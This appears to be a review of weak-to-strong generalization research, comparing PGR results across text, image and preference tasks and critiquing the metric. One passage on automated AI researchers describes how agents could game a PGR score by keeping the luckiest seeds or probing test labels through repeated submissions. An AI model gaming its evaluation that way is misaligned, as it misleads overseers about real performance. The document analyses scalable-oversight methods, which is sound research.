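# Does Weak-to-Strong Generalization Depend on the Kind of Data? Text, Images, Audio, Video and Control Compared

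## How weak-to-strong experiments work and what their score measures

A capable pretrained model that trains on labels from a less capable model often becomes more accurate than the model that labelled its data. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization. They call the less capable model the weak supervisor or weak teacher, and the more capable one the strong student. The size of the student's gain seems to differ between language, images and control (choosing actions, as a robot does). It is hard to tell whether the kind of data, or modality, causes the difference, because experiments on different modalities also tend to use different models, training methods and ways of scoring.

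### The three training runs

The OpenAI study *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) set out the design that later work has mostly followed. The design starts with a task for which the researchers have the correct labels and takes three training runs.

1. The weak supervisor. The researchers fine-tune a small pretrained model (that is, train it further on the task) with correct labels for part of the data, typically half. The small model then labels the other half, mistakes included.
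2. The strong student. A larger pretrained model trains on that other half with the small model's labels. It never sees the correct ones.
3. The strong ceiling. A fresh copy of the larger model trains on the correct labels.

All three models are then scored on the same test. The simplest version of the second run is naive fine-tuning, which trains the student on the weak labels without correcting for their errors.

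In Burns and colleagues' experiments, students beat their teachers in almost every setting, even though the training pushes a student to copy its teacher. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the student would copy the teacher's errors too and do no better. Burns and colleagues had reason to expect more, because a large pretrained model may already represent the task well internally (they speak of the task's salience to the model). The weak labels would then only need to draw out what the model has already learned.

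Weak-to-strong experiments simulate a problem that nobody can yet study directly. People train today's assistants partly by judging their outputs, which works as long as the judge can tell good output from bad. But if a model wrote a million lines of complicated code, no human could review them adequately. Burns and colleagues simulate this situation by using a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the superhuman system. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the set-up in the same terms. The experiments are inexpensive, work with any pair of models, and need no human labellers.

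The experiment is also an imperfect analogy. Future models may be much better at imitating human mistakes than today's large models are at imitating the mistakes of small ones, and pretraining data may already contain human answers to the test tasks (pretraining leakage). The third run needs correct labels, which nobody has in the situation the experiment imitates, so researchers can compute the score described next only in the experiment.

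### Performance gap recovered

The usual score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student score − weak score) / (ceiling score − weak score)

If the teacher answers 60 percent of the test questions correctly, the student 70 percent and the ceiling 80 percent, the student has gained 10 of a possible 20 points, so PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as if it had trained on correct labels. Many papers report PGR as a percentage.

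If the teacher stays at 60 but the ceiling drops to 62, a student at 61 again has a PGR of 0.5. But a lucky draw of test questions could put that same student at 62, for a PGR of 1, and an unlucky draw could put it at 60, for a PGR of 0. One point of noise in the student's score moves PGR by 50 percentage points, compared with 5 when the ceiling is 80. In general, one point of accuracy changes PGR by 100 / (ceiling − weak) percentage points. Errors in measuring the ceiling matter too. If the ceiling is mistakenly measured as 61, the student at 61 appears to have recovered the whole gap.

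So the test needs to be large when the gap is small. A model that gets 61 percent of n questions right has a standard error of √(0.61 × 0.39 / n). Suppose we want the noise in the student's score to shift PGR by no more than 10 percentage points, at one standard error. A gap of 20 points then calls for about 600 test questions, and a gap of 2 points calls for about 60,000. (The three models normally take the same test, so some of the luck cancels and the true requirement is somewhat lower. The hundredfold difference remains.)

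### Where PGR breaks down

Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, ran the three-step design on several pairs of open language models. Two of their runs show that failures of very different sizes can have almost the same PGR. In one, on grade-school maths problems, the teacher scored 11.6 percent, the ceiling was 12.6 percent and the naive student scored 9.2 percent. The student was 2.4 points below its teacher, and its PGR was −2.43. In the other, which used a different pair of models on questions of everyday ethics, the student scored 60.5 percent, 18.5 points below its teacher's 79.0 percent, and its PGR was −2.44.

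PGR is undefined when the teacher matches the ceiling, because the formula divides by zero. If the teacher beats the ceiling, the denominator is negative and the sign of the score flips. This happened to Guo and Yang on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense inference, where the teacher scored 89.4 percent and the ceiling 89.1. They rightly declared PGR invalid there and left the cells blank. The formula would have given their naive student, which had dropped to 86.6 percent, a PGR of about +9. It would have given about −2 to a student that trained only on the teacher's more reliable labels and reached 90.0 percent, ahead of both teacher and ceiling.

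A weak teacher can beat the ceiling because the two pretrained models are close in ability or because the strong model lacks useful pretraining. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for the second case, in a simplified setting with very high-dimensional data. There, a strong model that starts from random weights learns almost nothing even from correct labels, and performs worse than any weak teacher whose predictions have some fixed correlation with the truth. PGR would be meaningless in such a setting, which matters for modalities where large pretrained models are scarce.

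PGR can also become very large, in either direction, when its denominator, the gap between teacher and ceiling, is very small. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports one PGR of 1537.5 percent and another of −1315.4 percent for reward models, which predict which of two replies a person would prefer. The paper also reports the raw gain, the student's accuracy minus the teacher's, which is much more informative in such cases. A single task with a tiny gap can also dominate an average over many tasks. Burns and colleagues took the median over their 22 language benchmarks, which gives some protection.

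Values above 1 need a different explanation. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) filtered the teacher's answers to maths problems and had the partly trained student answer the problems the filter removed. One student scored 21.8 percent on a 500-question test, a PGR of 126.83 percent. Their figures imply a teacher score of about 11.4 percent and a ceiling of about 19.6 percent, so the student passed the ceiling by 2.2 points, or 11 questions. The standard error on a test of that size is about 1.8 points, so luck could explain that one result. Luck is a less convincing explanation for the whole study, because three of the four combinations of model family and benchmark ended with a PGR above 100 percent at their best setting, although picking the best setting also raises the scores.

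The ceiling is probably just the result of one more training run, with its own data and settings, and a student trained on better-chosen examples can exceed it. Anthropic therefore overstates what a PGR of 1 means when it describes it as the best performance that the strong model could possibly deliver.

Repeated scoring can also inflate PGR. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues let AI agents search for better training methods and submit predictions for a PGR score as often as they liked. As Wen and colleagues acknowledge, this turned the test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. An agent could try many random seeds and keep the luckiest. It could also find the correct label for a question by changing only that prediction and checking which answer gave the higher PGR. Human teams do the same thing more slowly whenever they tune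 a method against its test score. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against correct labels many times during development, and held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks as a safeguard.

### The outperforming ratio

PGR leaves out an option that is often open in practice. Someone has to have correct labels in order to train the teacher. Why not skip the teacher and train the strong model on those labels directly? Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, use a second measure for this comparison, the outperforming ratio (OPR):

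OPR = error of the strong model trained on the few correct labels / error of the student

Above 1, the detour through the teacher was worth it. Below 1, direct training would have given a better model for less computation.

The invented example shows how the two measures can part ways. The student at 70 percent has an error rate of 30. Suppose that the strong model, trained directly on the teacher's own labelled examples, reaches 75 percent, an error rate of 25. OPR is then 25/30, or about 0.83, while PGR is still 0.5. The student did learn more than its teacher knew, and the experimenter would still have done better without the teacher. (Dong and colleagues work with squared prediction error, not error rates, but the logic carries over.)

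They saw this pattern in a simulation in which the teacher and student relied on largely the same features of the data. The student did better than its teacher but worse than the directly trained model. In another simulation, the student did better than the directly trained model at first, but direct training overtook it as the number of correct labels grew.

The ratio does not include the ceiling, so a narrow gap between teacher and ceiling does not distort it. But it requires a fourth training run that the standard design lacks. It is also less informative about the question that motivated these experiments, because people supervising a system beyond their own judgement would have no correct labels for the hard cases.

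### Weak models and weak labels

Burns and colleagues call weak-to-strong learning a special type of weakly supervised learning, the older and wider practice of training on unreliable labels from any source. Training a speech recogniser on error-ridden captions is weak supervision, and so is training a robot policy on attempts that a crude hand-written rule has marked as successes. Much of the evidence on audio and robots is of this kind, and it bears only indirectly on whether a weaker model can teach a stronger one.

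One reason is that part of the formula may be missing. A collection of captions has an error rate, but it can't be scored on the student's test, so there is no weak score to subtract. Often there is no ceiling score either, because nobody has corrected the captions for the same recordings. The source of the labels also need not be weaker than the student, since a person who types captions carelessly may still understand speech far better than the model that learns from them.

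The errors also differ in kind, since a small model tends to fail on particular sorts of examples. Burns and colleagues consider such errors much harder to deal with than uniform noise. In a small synthetic test, they flipped labels at random, and the student became far more accurate than its labels. But when the teacher's mistakes were ones the student could reproduce exactly, the student improved very little, even though the labels were just as accurate overall. A speech model that is more accurate than its noisy transcripts may therefore be doing something closer to averaging out random errors than to correcting a teacher's systematic ones.

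### What changes along with the kind of data

PGR can vary widely even within one modality. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained a teacher on ordinary photographs and then had it label corrupted ones for the student. PGR was negative for 11 of the 19 types of corruption. A difference in PGR between images and text could therefore have many causes other than modality.

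Even within a single study the procedure rarely stays fixed. Burns and colleagues used the same three runs throughout, but the details varied with the task:

| | Language benchmarks | Chess puzzles | Preference between replies | Photographs (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | one of two classes | a move, written as text | the better of two replies | one of 1,000 classes |
| Weak label | a probability | the teacher's single most likely move | a probability | AlexNet's prediction |
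| What trains | whole model | whole model | whole model | linear probe |
| Passes over the data | 2, with early stopping | 5 | 1 | 5 or 20 |

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a model's internal features while the model stays unchanged. AlexNet is an image classifier from 2012.

Five things usually change when the modality changes, and any comparison between modalities has to account for them.

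1. The gap between teacher and student. In the photograph experiment AlexNet, at 56.6 percent, taught two students. One gained 4.1 points and had a PGR of 57.8 percent. The other gained 7.6 points and had a PGR of only 41.5 percent, because its ceiling was much higher. The gap is also a choice that researchers make: Wen and colleagues picked their two models partly because the gap between them was substantial.

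2. The metric. Classifiers usually get an accuracy and robots a success rate, while Jeon and colleagues used accuracy for classification and, for generated text, the share of comparisons that a GPT-4o judge awarded to the model. PGR does not survive a change of metric. Imagine a teacher, student and ceiling that choose the right action 90, 95 and 99 percent of the time. Scored step by step, PGR is 0.56. If the task takes 50 steps, and any one mistake ruins it, the success rates are about 0.5, 7.7 and 60.5 percent, and PGR is 0.12. The models are the same in both cases.

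3. The type of output. On a balanced two-class task a teacher that guesses is right half the time, whereas a guessed chess move is nearly always wrong. The label itself may be a probability, which carries the teacher's doubt along with its verdict, or a single answer, which does not. With actions there is the further complication that an early mistake changes what the model meets next.

4. Full fine-tuning or a linear probe. On a subset of the language benchmarks, with correct labels, fine-tuning the whole model gave 82 percent accuracy and a linear probe 72. The choice of method therefore moves the ceiling by ten points before any weak label comes into it. The moment at which training stops matters as well. Stopping the language students at their best point, which takes correct labels to find, raised PGR by 15 percentage points over the end of training. For preference prediction it added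 about 5.

5. Whether pretraining used labels. The students in the photograph experiment were DINO models, which learn from images without any human labels. The language students had pretrained on text that very probably included questions like those in the tests, together with people's answers. The chess students had seen recorded games by fairly strong players. A lower PGR on images might reflect that difference in preparation and have nothing to do with pixels.

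## Experiments that run one procedure on several kinds of data

The cleanest test of whether modality matters would run one procedure on several kinds of data and change nothing else. The original study by Burns and colleagues and the work on distribution shift by Jeon and colleagues come fairly close, but neither team set out to compare modalities, and both changed other things along with the data. A few theoretical papers also cover more than one kind of data, though their experiments mainly check a formula. Dong and colleagues used images and sentiment text, and *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) and *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) both used molecules and language.

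### Three text tasks, three different results

Burns and colleagues took their teachers and students from the GPT-4 family, language models that share a general architecture and a pretraining dataset. The largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. With naive fine-tuning, results differed greatly across the three tasks.

On the 22 language benchmarks, which cover subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, students recovered more than 20 percent of the gap even when the teacher was very weak and the student had many orders of magnitude more compute. PGR rose with the size of both the teacher and the student, and was often above 50 percent for the largest students.

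On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest teachers and could exceed 40 percent when the teacher was only a little smaller than the student. For a given teacher, PGR fell as the student grew, whereas it rose on the language benchmarks. Some students with very weak teachers did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. PGR doesn't show this harm because its formula has no term for the strong model's performance before fine-tuning.

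Preference prediction, or reward modelling, gave the worst results. Students usually recovered about 10 percent of the gap and almost never more than 20 percent, even when teacher and student used fairly similar amounts of compute.

All three tasks take text as input. The chess models read a game as a string of moves in standard notation and write the next move. The reward models read a conversation and a candidate reply. PGR therefore ranged from about zero to more than half even though the modality, model family and pretraining data were the same. If one paper reported 50 percent on text and another 10 percent on video, the difference would be no larger than what a single laboratory found between two text tasks.

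The task did vary, and with it the form of the output, the form of the labels and the length of training. Burns and colleagues list the contrast between the language benchmarks and reward modelling among their open questions. The contrast also changes with the training method. PGR on reward modelling rose to 30 or 40 percent when they first trained the models on the text of the replies, ignoring the preferences, and then stopped training the student at its best point, which they again used correct labels to find.

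### Photographs

Only one experiment in the same study uses a different modality, photographs. AlexNet labelled the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. The students were linear probes on two DINO models, a ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) and the stronger ViT-B/8 (a vision transformer). Burns and colleagues trained the probes on 40,000 of the images and tested them on the other 10,000.

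| Student | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | Points gained | Points still missing | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 7.6 | 10.7 | 41.5% |

The ViT-B/8 gained more points but has the lower PGR because its ceiling is higher. It is the better choice for someone who simply wants a good classifier, but it is also the more worrying model for someone concerned about how much ability weak labels fail to elicit, since it fell 10.7 points short of its ceiling. This complicates comparisons between modalities, because the same gain in accuracy will tend to produce a lower PGR where the pretrained models are excellent.

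Chance also affects the comparison. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of a student's accuracy is about half a point. This equals about 7 points of PGR for the ResNet-50 and under 3 for the ViT-B/8, so the two PGRs differ by roughly two standard errors.

The uncertainty is larger when another team repeats the experiment. Jeon and colleagues used the same teacher architecture, students and dataset, and got a PGR of 74.0 percent for the ResNet-50 (averaged over five random splits of the images, with a standard deviation of 5.7) and 61.0 percent for the ViT-B/8. The two students rank in the same order, but both figures are 16 to 20 points higher than those of Burns and colleagues. The ceilings barely differ between the studies. For the ResNet-50, the teacher's score barely differs either, so most of the change comes from the student being a little over one point more accurate. For the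 ViT-B/8, Jeon and colleagues had retrained AlexNet's final layer, which made the teacher slightly worse, but the student was still 2.6 points better. The reason may be that their search for good settings covered 30 to 100 passes over the data, while Burns and colleagues used 20 and 5. Since two careful teams with the same teacher architecture, students and photographs can differ by 16 to 20 points of PGR, a difference of that size between a text paper and an image paper is very weak evidence that the kind of data matters.

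The main language results are a poor comparison for the photograph results, because training changed all of the language students' weights. But Burns and colleagues also ran a subset of the language benchmarks with linear probes for both teacher and student, and the overall pattern was similar to that under full fine-tuning. They computed no single PGR for these runs, so we can only compare them roughly with the photograph results. If probes on text behave much like fine-tuning on text, we would expect a PGR between 20 percent and a little over 50 percent, depending on the teacher and the student. The two photograph results, 41.5 and 57.8 percent, lie inside that range or just above it, so they give no sign that weak labels work less well on images than on text.

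There is no proof that they work equally well, either. The language and image experiments differed in the number of classes and the kind of pretraining. The language teacher was a smaller model from the same family as its student, while AlexNet and DINO have different architectures and learned in different ways, so their mistakes may have less in common. There is also no common scale for comparing the gap between AlexNet and DINO with the gap between a small language model and GPT-4, so it is unclear which language result to compare with the image result. The image experiment shows that weak-to-strong generalization happens outside text, but it tested only two students of one teacher on one dataset, which is too little to establish how large the effect typically is there.

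### Changing the loss or the route

Naive fine-tuning is only the baseline. Burns and colleagues also tried to stop the student from copying its teacher's mistakes, and their most successful method on the language benchmarks was an auxiliary confidence loss. It gives the student a second target, namely its own current opinion:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂(x))

Here f(x) is the probability the student assigns to "yes" on example x, and f_w(x) is the teacher's probability. f̂(x) is the student's own answer, which is 1 if f(x) is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for predicted probabilities that differ from a target. The weight α sets how much the student's own answer counts.

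The formula is equivalent to training the student on a blend of the two answers, (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂(x). Suppose the teacher gives a statement a 0.30 probability of being true, the student gives it 0.80, and the threshold is 0.50. Naive fine-tuning pulls the student towards 0.30. With α at 0.75, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, where the 1 is the student's prediction after thresholding, so the target stays close to the student's original 0.80. The teacher's error then does little damage if the student is right, but the loss entrenches the student's error if it is wrong, so the method depends on a student that is usually right when the two disagree.

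α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others, so that the student first learns the task from the teacher. The threshold is adjusted so that exactly half of each batch counts as "yes", which stops the student from drifting towards the same answer for every example. This adjustment relies on knowing that the classes are balanced, and it is practical only when there are few classes.

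With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 25 percent to nearly 80. On many individual benchmarks, the student recovered almost the whole gap. For smaller students, the loss was slightly worse than naive fine-tuning. It also failed to help, or did harm, when teacher and student were close in size, and on datasets where larger models do worse even with correct labels. Still, the gain of about 55 points came from changing only the training objective, and it is far larger than any difference between text and photographs in the naive results.

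In bootstrapping, a small model teaches a slightly larger one, which then labels new data for the next size up, and so on, so that no model has to learn directly from a much smaller one. On chess, Burns and colleagues used two intermediate models before the final student and a new set of 50,000 puzzles at each step. The students' accuracy kept rising as they grew larger relative to the original teacher, whereas under naive training it had levelled off. The largest students benefited most. In preliminary tests, bootstrapping gave only small improvements on the language benchmarks and none on reward modelling.

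Their explanation is that small steps help when PGR is much higher across small gaps than across large ones. This was true on chess, but on the other two tasks PGR rose with the gap or stayed roughly level, so there was little to gain from dividing the gap into steps. All three tasks use text, so modality can't explain where bootstrapping worked.

Jeon and colleagues later ran both methods on photographs and on text. The text was Amazon product reviews, which the models had to classify by sentiment. In these runs, the teacher labelled the same kind of data it had trained on.

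| Task and models | Gap between teacher and ceiling (points) | Naive PGR | With confidence loss | With bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, AlexNet to DINO ViT-B/8 | 19.6 | 61.0% | 68.1% | 55.4% |
| Reviews, Llama 1B to 8B | 1.6 | 31.0% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Reviews, Qwen 0.5B to 7B | 1.7 | 52.6% | 27.4% | 36.0% |

The confidence loss helped on images and hurt on text. It had helped on language in the earlier study, so the size of the gap between teacher and ceiling explains the result better than the kind of data does. On the reviews the ceiling was less than two points above the teacher, and Burns and colleagues had already seen the method do harm when the gap was small. The drops on text are also tiny when measured in accuracy. For the Llama pair, the fall in PGR from 31.0 to 17.3 percent is a fifth of a point of accuracy. Bootstrapping lowered PGR in all three rows of the table.

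### When the teacher labels unfamiliar data

In Burns and colleagues' experiments, the teacher labels the same kind of data it learned from. Human supervisors will often have to label unfamiliar data. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who is used to one type of scan and misreads images from a different machine. To imitate this, they train the teacher on one distribution of data, then train and test the student on another. The ceiling model also trains on the second distribution, with correct labels, so only the teacher labels data unlike what it trained on.

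Their test with corrupted photographs is the best controlled comparison in either study, because the task, the teacher, the student and the modality all stay the same and only the quality of the images changes. AlexNet taught the ResNet-50 version of DINO, with these results:

| Images that the teacher labels | Teacher's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 56.3 | 64.0 | 74.0% |
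| Altered colour saturation | 45.7 | 59.7 | 44.4% |
| Elastic distortion | 40.2 | 52.6 | 19.6% |
| JPEG compression | 37.7 | 53.0 | 9.6% |
| Pixelation | 29.1 | 49.4 | 5.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 5.1 | 40.1 | −1.0% |
| Glass blur | 10.7 | 30.9 | −9.0% |

PGR falls much faster than the teacher's accuracy. JPEG compression lowers AlexNet's accuracy by about a third and eliminates nearly all of the recovery. This is partly because the gap between the teacher and the strong model widens, but the student's gain over the teacher also shrinks, from about 5.7 points on clean images to about 1.5. At the bottom of the table, AlexNet is wrong on nearly every image, but a strong model trained on correct labels still reaches 31 to 40 percent accuracy. Its features therefore contain usable information that training on AlexNet's labels does not extract.

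The 11 negative results out of 19 that the study highlights come from averaging results over two ways of preparing the teacher. PGR was negative for 6 of the 19 corruptions when the teacher was AlexNet as published, and for 14 when Jeon and colleagues used AlexNets whose final layer they had retrained. Retraining one layer of the teacher therefore more than doubled the number of negative results. Most of the negative values are close to zero, so it is often fairer to say that the student failed to improve than that it got worse.

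### Learning which teacher to trust

Jeon and colleagues propose a remedy, RAVEN, that uses several teachers. Most of their experiments use three, which differ only in the random seed used to train them. Such teachers are about equally accurate on familiar data, but their accuracy varies much more on unfamiliar data, where the student can gain by learning from the most accurate one. However, there are no correct labels to show which teacher that is.

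RAVEN trains the student on a weighted mixture of the teachers' predictions and learns the weights along with the student:

L = CE(f_s(x), θ₁f₁(x) + θ₂f₂(x) + … + θ_M f_M(x)), with θ₁ + … + θ_M = 1

f_s(x) is the student's prediction, f₁(x) to f_M(x) are the predictions of the M teachers, and θ₁ to θ_M are their weights. Training has two stages.

1. The student trains only on easy examples, meaning those on which all the teachers give the same answer. The weights stay equal. This stage takes between 10 and 50 percent of the training.
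2. The student trains on all the examples. At each step the procedure updates the student to fit the current mixture, and also updates the weights to fit the current student.

The weights should move towards the best teacher. With the student held fixed, the loss is the sum of each teacher's weight times its disagreement with the student, so shifting weight to the teacher that disagrees least with the student lowers the loss. The student has good features from pretraining and has learned in the first stage from examples on which the teachers were unanimous, so its guesses tend to be closest to those of the most accurate teacher. Without the first stage, weight could shift to whichever teacher happened to resemble the student's untrained classifier.

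The argument assumes that the teachers as a group usually agree with the best one among them. If they share a mistake, the student will learn it in the first stage, and a teacher that often makes it will then look reliable. The assumption mostly held in the image experiments, where the most accurate teacher received the largest weight in most runs. On average, RAVEN even did slightly better than a student that learned only from the best of the three teachers, with a PGR of 16.1 percent against 15.0 percent.

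The table below gives the main results. The shifted image tasks use animal photos from cameras in new locations (iWildCam), tissue slides from a new hospital (Camelyon17) and satellite images from a different period (FMoW). The text tasks shift to reviews by new reviewers, or from Indian to American medical exam questions. The preference tasks shift from judging helpfulness to judging harmlessness, or from judging summaries to judging how human a reply sounds.

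| Data | Shift? | Teacher | Ceiling | Naive PGR | RAVEN PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images: ImageNet | no | 54.9 | 74.5 | 61.0% | 66.3% |
| Images: iWildCam | yes | 43.8 | 94.8 | 4.2% | 16.3% |
| Images: Camelyon17 | yes | 66.9 | 97.9 | 2.5% | 21.5% |
| Images: FMoW | yes | 26.2 | 59.7 | −1.3% | 10.1% |
| Text: reviews, Llama 1B to 8B | no | 69.7 | 71.3 | 31.0% | 44.0% |
| Text: reviews, Llama 1B to 8B | yes | 68.2 | 72.2 | 10.9% | 74.6% |
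| Text: reviews, Qwen 0.5B to 7B | no | 67.7 | 69.4 | 52.6% | 72.0% |
| Text: reviews, Qwen 0.5B to 7B | yes | 66.3 | 70.8 | 30.4% | 85.9% |
| Text: reviews, Qwen 0.5B to 14B | yes | 66.3 | 75.7 | 49.7% | 53.6% |
| Text: medical exams, Qwen 0.5B to Meditron 7B | yes | 25.7 | 27.6 | 17.9% | 42.6% |
| Text: medical exams, Qwen 0.5B to Meditron 70B | yes | 25.7 | 36.4 | 17.5% | 19.0% |
| Preferences: harmlessness | no | 59.8 | 67.0 | 23.3% | 52.8% |
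| Preferences: helpfulness to harmlessness | yes | 59.8 | 67.0 | 21.8% | 58.9% |
| Preferences: summaries to human-like replies | yes | 57.5 | 83.0 | 40.6% | 50.5% |

(The teacher and ceiling columns show accuracy for images and text, and a win rate for preferences. For the image rows the PGR does not follow exactly from the average accuracies, probably because Jeon and colleagues computed it for each run and then averaged.)

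### Does shift hurt images more than text?

Under shift, naive PGR is close to zero on images and 11 to 50 percent on text. This difference doesn't establish that weak-to-strong generalization depends on the kind of data, because PGR also depends on how far the ceiling is above the teacher. On iWildCam, the naive student gained 3.0 points over its teacher, a PGR of 4 percent because the ceiling was 51 points above the teacher. On shifted reviews, the Qwen 7B student gained 1.35 points, a PGR of 30 percent because the ceiling was only 4.4 points above the teacher. The image student gained more points, but its gain is noisier, since the accuracy of the iWildCam teachers varied by several points from run to run.

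The shifts also differ in severity. The text teachers were about 1.5 points less accurate on new reviewers than on familiar ones, while the mildest of the 19 image corruptions lowered AlexNet's accuracy by more than 10 points. There is no agreed way to tell whether a new hospital is as large a shift for an image model as a new reviewer is for a language model, so the two columns can't be compared fairly.

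Even within text, the effect of the shift is less clear than it looks from PGR alone. Naive PGR fell by about 20 points for both pairs tested with and without the shift. But with the shift, the Llama student's gain fell only from 0.49 points to 0.43, and the Qwen student's rose from 0.90 to 1.35. PGR fell because the gap between teacher and ceiling more than doubled in both cases. The shifted text runs also had more training data, as Jeon and colleagues point out, so the two conditions differ in more than how familiar the data is. The corrupted photographs are much better evidence that shift does harm, because there the student's gain shrank too.

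The preference results are harder to compare with the classification results because the training method, metric and output all differ. The teacher is a reward model, and the student trains on its preference labels with direct preference optimization, which makes the chosen reply more likely and the rejected one less likely. The score is the student's win rate as judged by GPT-4o. RAVEN's loss also had to change, because the standard preference loss doesn't include the teachers' weights. Shift lowered the naive PGR on harmlessness only slightly, from 23.3 to 21.8 percent, but the shifted runs had three times as much training data. The teacher's score is also identical to two decimal places in the two harmlessness rows, although one teacher was trained on harmlessness judgements and the other on helpfulness judgements, which is hard to explain unless the same measurement was used for both.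 I would not read much into the difference between those two rows, or into the contrast with the 10 percent reported by Burns and colleagues, who scored the accuracy of preference predictions rather than the replies of a model trained on them.

### Does RAVEN work better on text?

The largest PGR gains in the table are on shifted reviews, where RAVEN raised PGR from 10.9 to 74.6 percent for the Llama pair and from 30.4 to 85.9 percent for the smaller Qwen pair. PGR rose less on images, but accuracy rose more. RAVEN added between 3.8 and 6.0 points of accuracy over naive training on the three shifted image tasks, compared with 2.5 points for each of those text students.

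RAVEN also uses three teachers, while naive training uses one. To measure how much the extra teachers help, Jeon and colleagues tested a plain average of the three. On the shifted images, averaging alone raised mean PGR from 1.8 to 10.4 percent, more than half of the total improvement, and adding the learned weights and the easy-example stage raised it to 16.1 percent. On the shifted reviews, plain averaging did slightly worse than a single teacher for the Llama pair and the smaller Qwen pair, so the whole improvement for those pairs must come from the rest of the method.

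It is not obvious how RAVEN gains 2.5 points on text. The method relies on some teachers coping with unfamiliar data better than others. That fits iWildCam, where the teachers' accuracy has a standard deviation of 6.6 points, but the figures for the two review teachers are only 0.02 and 0.06. If those numbers describe the spread between individual teachers, picking out the best of them could not add 2.5 points. Perhaps the easy-example stage produces most of the gain on text, or perhaps the mixture corrects errors on which the teachers differ even though their overall accuracy is the same. The ablation covers only images, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

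The advantage on text also nearly disappears with larger students. RAVEN raised PGR by 4 points for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen student and by 1.5 points for the 70-billion-parameter Meditron. With the same data and teacher model, it raised PGR by 56 and 25 points for the 7-billion-parameter students.

This dependence on the particular pair of models runs through a further set of experiments, in which Jeon and colleagues varied the models and averaged PGR over their classification tasks. Naive fine-tuning gave the following:

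| Text pair | Naive PGR | Image pair | Naive PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to Llama 1B | 3.3% | SqueezeNet to DINO ViT-S/8 | 14.2% |
| GPT-2 to Qwen 0.5B | 11.0% | SqueezeNet to DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 14.3% |
| GPT-2 to Llama 8B | 16.7% | ResNet-18 to DINO ViT-S/8 | 20.2% |
| GPT-2 to Qwen 7B | 29.5% | ResNet-18 to DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 27.4% |

PGR averages 15 percent across the four text pairs and 19 percent across the four image pairs. These averages cover different tasks and degrees of shift, so the 4-point lead for images is weak evidence that the kind of data matters. Within text, with GPT-2 as the teacher, changing only the student moved PGR by 26 points.

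## Language tasks: how much results vary within one modality

Most weak-to-strong experiments have used text, so text results best show how much PGR varies within a single modality.

### The basic effect replicates, most improvements do not

EleutherAI, a non-profit group that studies open models, repeated the three training runs of Burns and colleagues with a teacher (Qwen1.5 0.5B) and a student (Llama 3 8B) from different families. It used 25 datasets, most of them from the original study. Every model was nearly perfect on four of these, so there was no gap to recover. PGR was positive on the other 21.

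EleutherAI decided when to stop training the student by checking how well it fit held-out weak labels, which requires no correct labels. The scores are not directly comparable with those of Burns and colleagues because EleutherAI measured the area under the ROC curve (the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) instead of accuracy.

EleutherAI then tried to raise PGR, mostly without success. One experiment ran two rounds in which the trained student relabelled its training data and a fresh copy of the student learned from the new labels. This gave no consistent gain, and neither did adding an entropy penalty or training only on examples the student was unsure about. EleutherAI also used simple classifiers on the student's middle-layer features to make predictions, relabel the data, or remove the most suspicious tenth of the weak labels. Overall, these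 methods did worse than ordinary training.

The confidence loss came closest to working. It beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but a paired t-test gave p = 0.135 and a rank test p = 0.079. The number of wins alone is stronger evidence, since a fair coin comes up heads 16 or more times in 21 only about 1.3 percent of the time. The t-test and rank test give weaker evidence because they also account for the size of the differences, and the few losses were comparatively large.

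EleutherAI concluded that ordinary training may already draw out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. That is plausible for this pair of models on fairly easy benchmarks, but it was badly wrong for predicting which of two chat replies people prefer, the kind of task on which Burns and colleagues had their worst results.

### From 0.23 to 0.97 on one task

Wen and colleagues gave the chat-preference problem to a team of AI agents. Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat was the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base the student, and the test mixed data like the training data with data from other benchmarks. First, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods:

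- training on all the weak labels
- training only on the confident ones
- drawing answers out of the student without labels
- training the student to write critiques that help the teacher judge

The best of the four reached a PGR of 0.23.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, or 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000. They ran their own experiments and shared results and code through a forum. Each started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data, and together they reached 0.97. In a run where all nine started without a suggestion, they soon converged on similar ideas, and Anthropic reports a result almost three times the human baseline.

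The best method that Wen and colleagues describe in detail scored 0.93. It works like this:

1. The student reads each pair of replies in both orders. A probe searches its internal features for a direction that gives consistent verdicts, so that preferring the first reply in one order means preferring the second in the other. The search needs no labels, but it can't tell which end of the direction means "better". The weak labels decide that by majority.
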